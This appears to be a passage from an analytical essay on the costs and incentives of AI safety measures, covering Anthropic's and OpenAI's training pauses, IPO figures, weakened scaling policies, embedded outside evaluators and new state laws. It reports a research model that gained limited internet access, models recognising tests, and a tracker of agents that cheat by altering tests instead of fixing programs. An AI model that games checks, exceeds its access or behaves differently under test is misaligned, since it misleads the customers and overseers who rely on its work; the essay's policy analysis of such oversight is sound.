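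Stanciuc notes that Anthropic has other open disputes with Washington, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls. These may not all result from its safety positions, since large technology companies often face such inquiries. Nobody outside the government knows how many of these disputes Anthropic would have faced if it had said nothing about safety.

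### What pauses and delays cost

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company says it paused after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was an act of restraint, but it also kept OpenAI from losing control of its own systems, which would have been expensive for the company.

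In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training of its next model. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes AI more capable.

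Amodei's essay gives no price for these measures, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's sales by 20% from the third quarter's level, and that its launch slips by the full six weeks. The lost revenue would be

42 days × $184 million × 0.2 = about $1.5 billion.

The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, unless customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime. The delay may even save some money, because Anthropic could use chips it isn't using for training to serve paying customers. It has been so short of computing power that it spent $5 billion on short-term rentals in one quarter.

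The benefit to everyone else also looks modest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so most of the 42 days would not postpone them. That is plausible because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and its rivals keep training. Under the invented figures above, Anthropic would give up roughly $600 million in sales for each day that dangerous capabilities are postponed.

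That comparison is a little unfair because the delay has purposes besides gaining time. If six weeks of security work stops someone from stealing the model, the public benefits even though the model arrives no later. The estimate of two to three days doesn't count this benefit, which nobody has measured.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. This doesn't establish that the market rewards restraint, because an event study needs a long record of how a share normally moves, and Anthropic's had traded on only six earlier days. Investors may also have been relieved that the delay was so short, or reacted to something unrelated.

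Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 per share. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, which Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, puts at 17% above the offer price. That implies an offer price of about $83, above the expected range. Buyers wanted the shares despite the warnings about safety. This shows that a reputation for caution doesn't frighten investors away from a fast-growing company, but not that they would accept slower growth in exchange for more caution.

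Companies respond when safeguards annoy customers. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models while preparing to sell shares. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

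Anthropic may have achieved this with more accurate filters, in which case customers gained and other people lost nothing, or it may have decided to block less. The advertised percentages are the same either way, and customers have no reason to ask which it was, so customer pressure rewards weaker filters as well as better ones.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies began publishing safety policies partly so that outsiders could hold them to their promises when competition made those promises hard to keep. The companies have since changed these policies in ways that let competition influence their safety decisions again.

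In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI included an exception in case a rival is less careful: "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions would make the exception awkward to use, but it still gives the least careful developer some influence over how careful OpenAI is.

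Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version committed the company not to go ahead with a model whose abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It also allowed an exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the commitment. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical article on a personal blog, describes the replacement as a set of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

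Kaplan's argument is sound if rivals would carry on regardless, and the AI Futures Project's estimate gives it some support. It is weaker if firms respond to each other's restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Every company can also make the same argument about its rivals, so a promise that lapses when rivals break theirs is least useful under intense competition.

Anthropic made the change in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms. It gave up a general promise to stop at a danger threshold but kept two specific limits, on surveillance and weapons, even though it lost a customer over them. One explanation is that the two limits affected a small part of its sales, while keeping the promise could have made it lose the lead on which its whole business depends.

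Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirmation that Anthropic won't slow down alone. In that account, the business plan relies on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks on its own. This counts against Mowshowitz's reading, though the delay was short and the company set its own terms. Criticism from people who work on AI safety, once Anthropic's closest allies, had been growing by then, so the company may also have wanted to repair that relationship.

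Anthropic may soon face a harder test. Rijo reports that in November the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would bring extra safety rules into effect. Anthropic now has public shareholders and about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If those rules prove expensive, its response will be better evidence than anything it has done so far.

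### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies give up less when they restore trust by letting outsiders watch. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the evaluator that had reported on Fable, now had much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

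Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. An evaluator who visits for two weeks to test a finished model sees only what the developer has prepared, while one who works inside the company can learn about a failed experiment or an ignored warning. That access matters more as models get better at recognising tests. The evaluators' reports could become the most convincing evidence available to customers and insurers, because the evaluators can publish findings that the company would rather keep quiet.

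But a bank examiner works for the government, so the bank can't dismiss them. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that hopes to stay may soften its criticism without being asked. The companies also set the scope. At OpenAI, each organisation works within an agreed area, so a serious problem could fall outside all four areas.

Critics of the companies complain more broadly that hosting evaluators is the easy part. Mowshowitz notes that it is the only part of Anthropic's plan to slow frontier AI development that the company was willing to adopt alone. That fits the incentives, since evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast but have no power to slow it down. The expense is also small. Even if hosting six evaluators cost $1 million each per year, the total would be less than an hour of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

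### Whether buyers reward honest agents

If customers reward any kind of safety, they should reward agents that don't cheat. An agent asked to fix a program might instead alter the test that shows the program is broken, leaving the customer who paid for the repair with a program that still doesn't work. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

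| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are big enough to matter to a business. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks on which it is as likely to cheat as on Gray Swan's, and each case of cheating costs $50 to find and repair. Using Astra instead of Fable would avoid 33 cases and save $1,650, so a buyer who knew this should be willing to pay up to $1.65 more per task for Astra. Most everyday tasks probably offer fewer chances to cheat, so the real saving would be smaller.

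It is too early to know whether buyers will respond, because the tracker is new. Comparing market shares wouldn't settle the question. Grok's developer might have fewer business customers than OpenAI because its model cheats, or because it is less capable or came later to the market. A customer who chose by brand would also learn almost nothing about honesty, since Google's two entries differ by nearly 55 percentage points.

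A better test would follow customers over time, since many can quickly change how much they use a model, as Anthropic warns its investors. Researchers could compare each model's sales before and after Gray Swan publishes a new result, particularly when a model's cheating falls but its price and other abilities stay the same. A clear response in sales would be good evidence that quality checks and published proof help sell models, but it would not show whether restraint does.

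The table also shows that a general reputation can mislead. In Zou's survey, most consumers who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more, yet OpenAI's model did better on this measure. Those consumers were judging earlier models and may have been thinking about privacy.

### How state laws share the cost

Three American states have begun to require some of what the leading companies did voluntarily.

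| Law | In force | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

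The California and New York details come from a November 2026 article in The Paypers, a trade publication. The audit requirement comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

If an audit costs $10 million a year, a developer that buys one voluntarily is $10 million a year worse off than a rival that doesn't, unless customers reward it. A law that makes every large developer buy one removes both that disadvantage and any advantage of being the only audited supplier. The law therefore helps a company that wanted audits for the public's sake and slightly hurts one that wanted them for marketing. Customers probably gain, since they can compare audits across suppliers instead of guessing why one company has none.

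New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares startups an expense that could put them out of business, but it also lets a small, careless developer undercut larger competitors. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter, so the fine alone would hardly persuade a company of its size to comply. Public embarrassment and the risk of losing customers who must themselves satisfy regulators are probably stronger reasons.

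Mandatory frameworks may also make companies promise less. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a strict voluntary promise can become a legal liability. Writing "we will stop training" carries a risk that writing "we will consider our options" avoids. Anthropic loosened its policy the month after the California law took effect. Kaplan attributed the change to competition, and the timing may be a coincidence, but every developer the law covers has an incentive to make weaker promises.

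These requirements concern disclosure, reporting and audits. Developers can still train as fast as they like, so a company that holds back bears the disadvantage alone. Amodei wants the law to go further. The essay that announced Anthropic's delay also proposes compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators embedded at AI companies. The law would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels if their safety and security had not kept pace.

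A rule of that kind would require every company it covers to accept delays like the six-week one, which a single company took on voluntarily. It would suit Anthropic, which already does much of this work, so rivals can reasonably suspect it of self-interest. The rule would bind only developers subject to American law. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and a strict national rule raises the same worry to a lesser degree.
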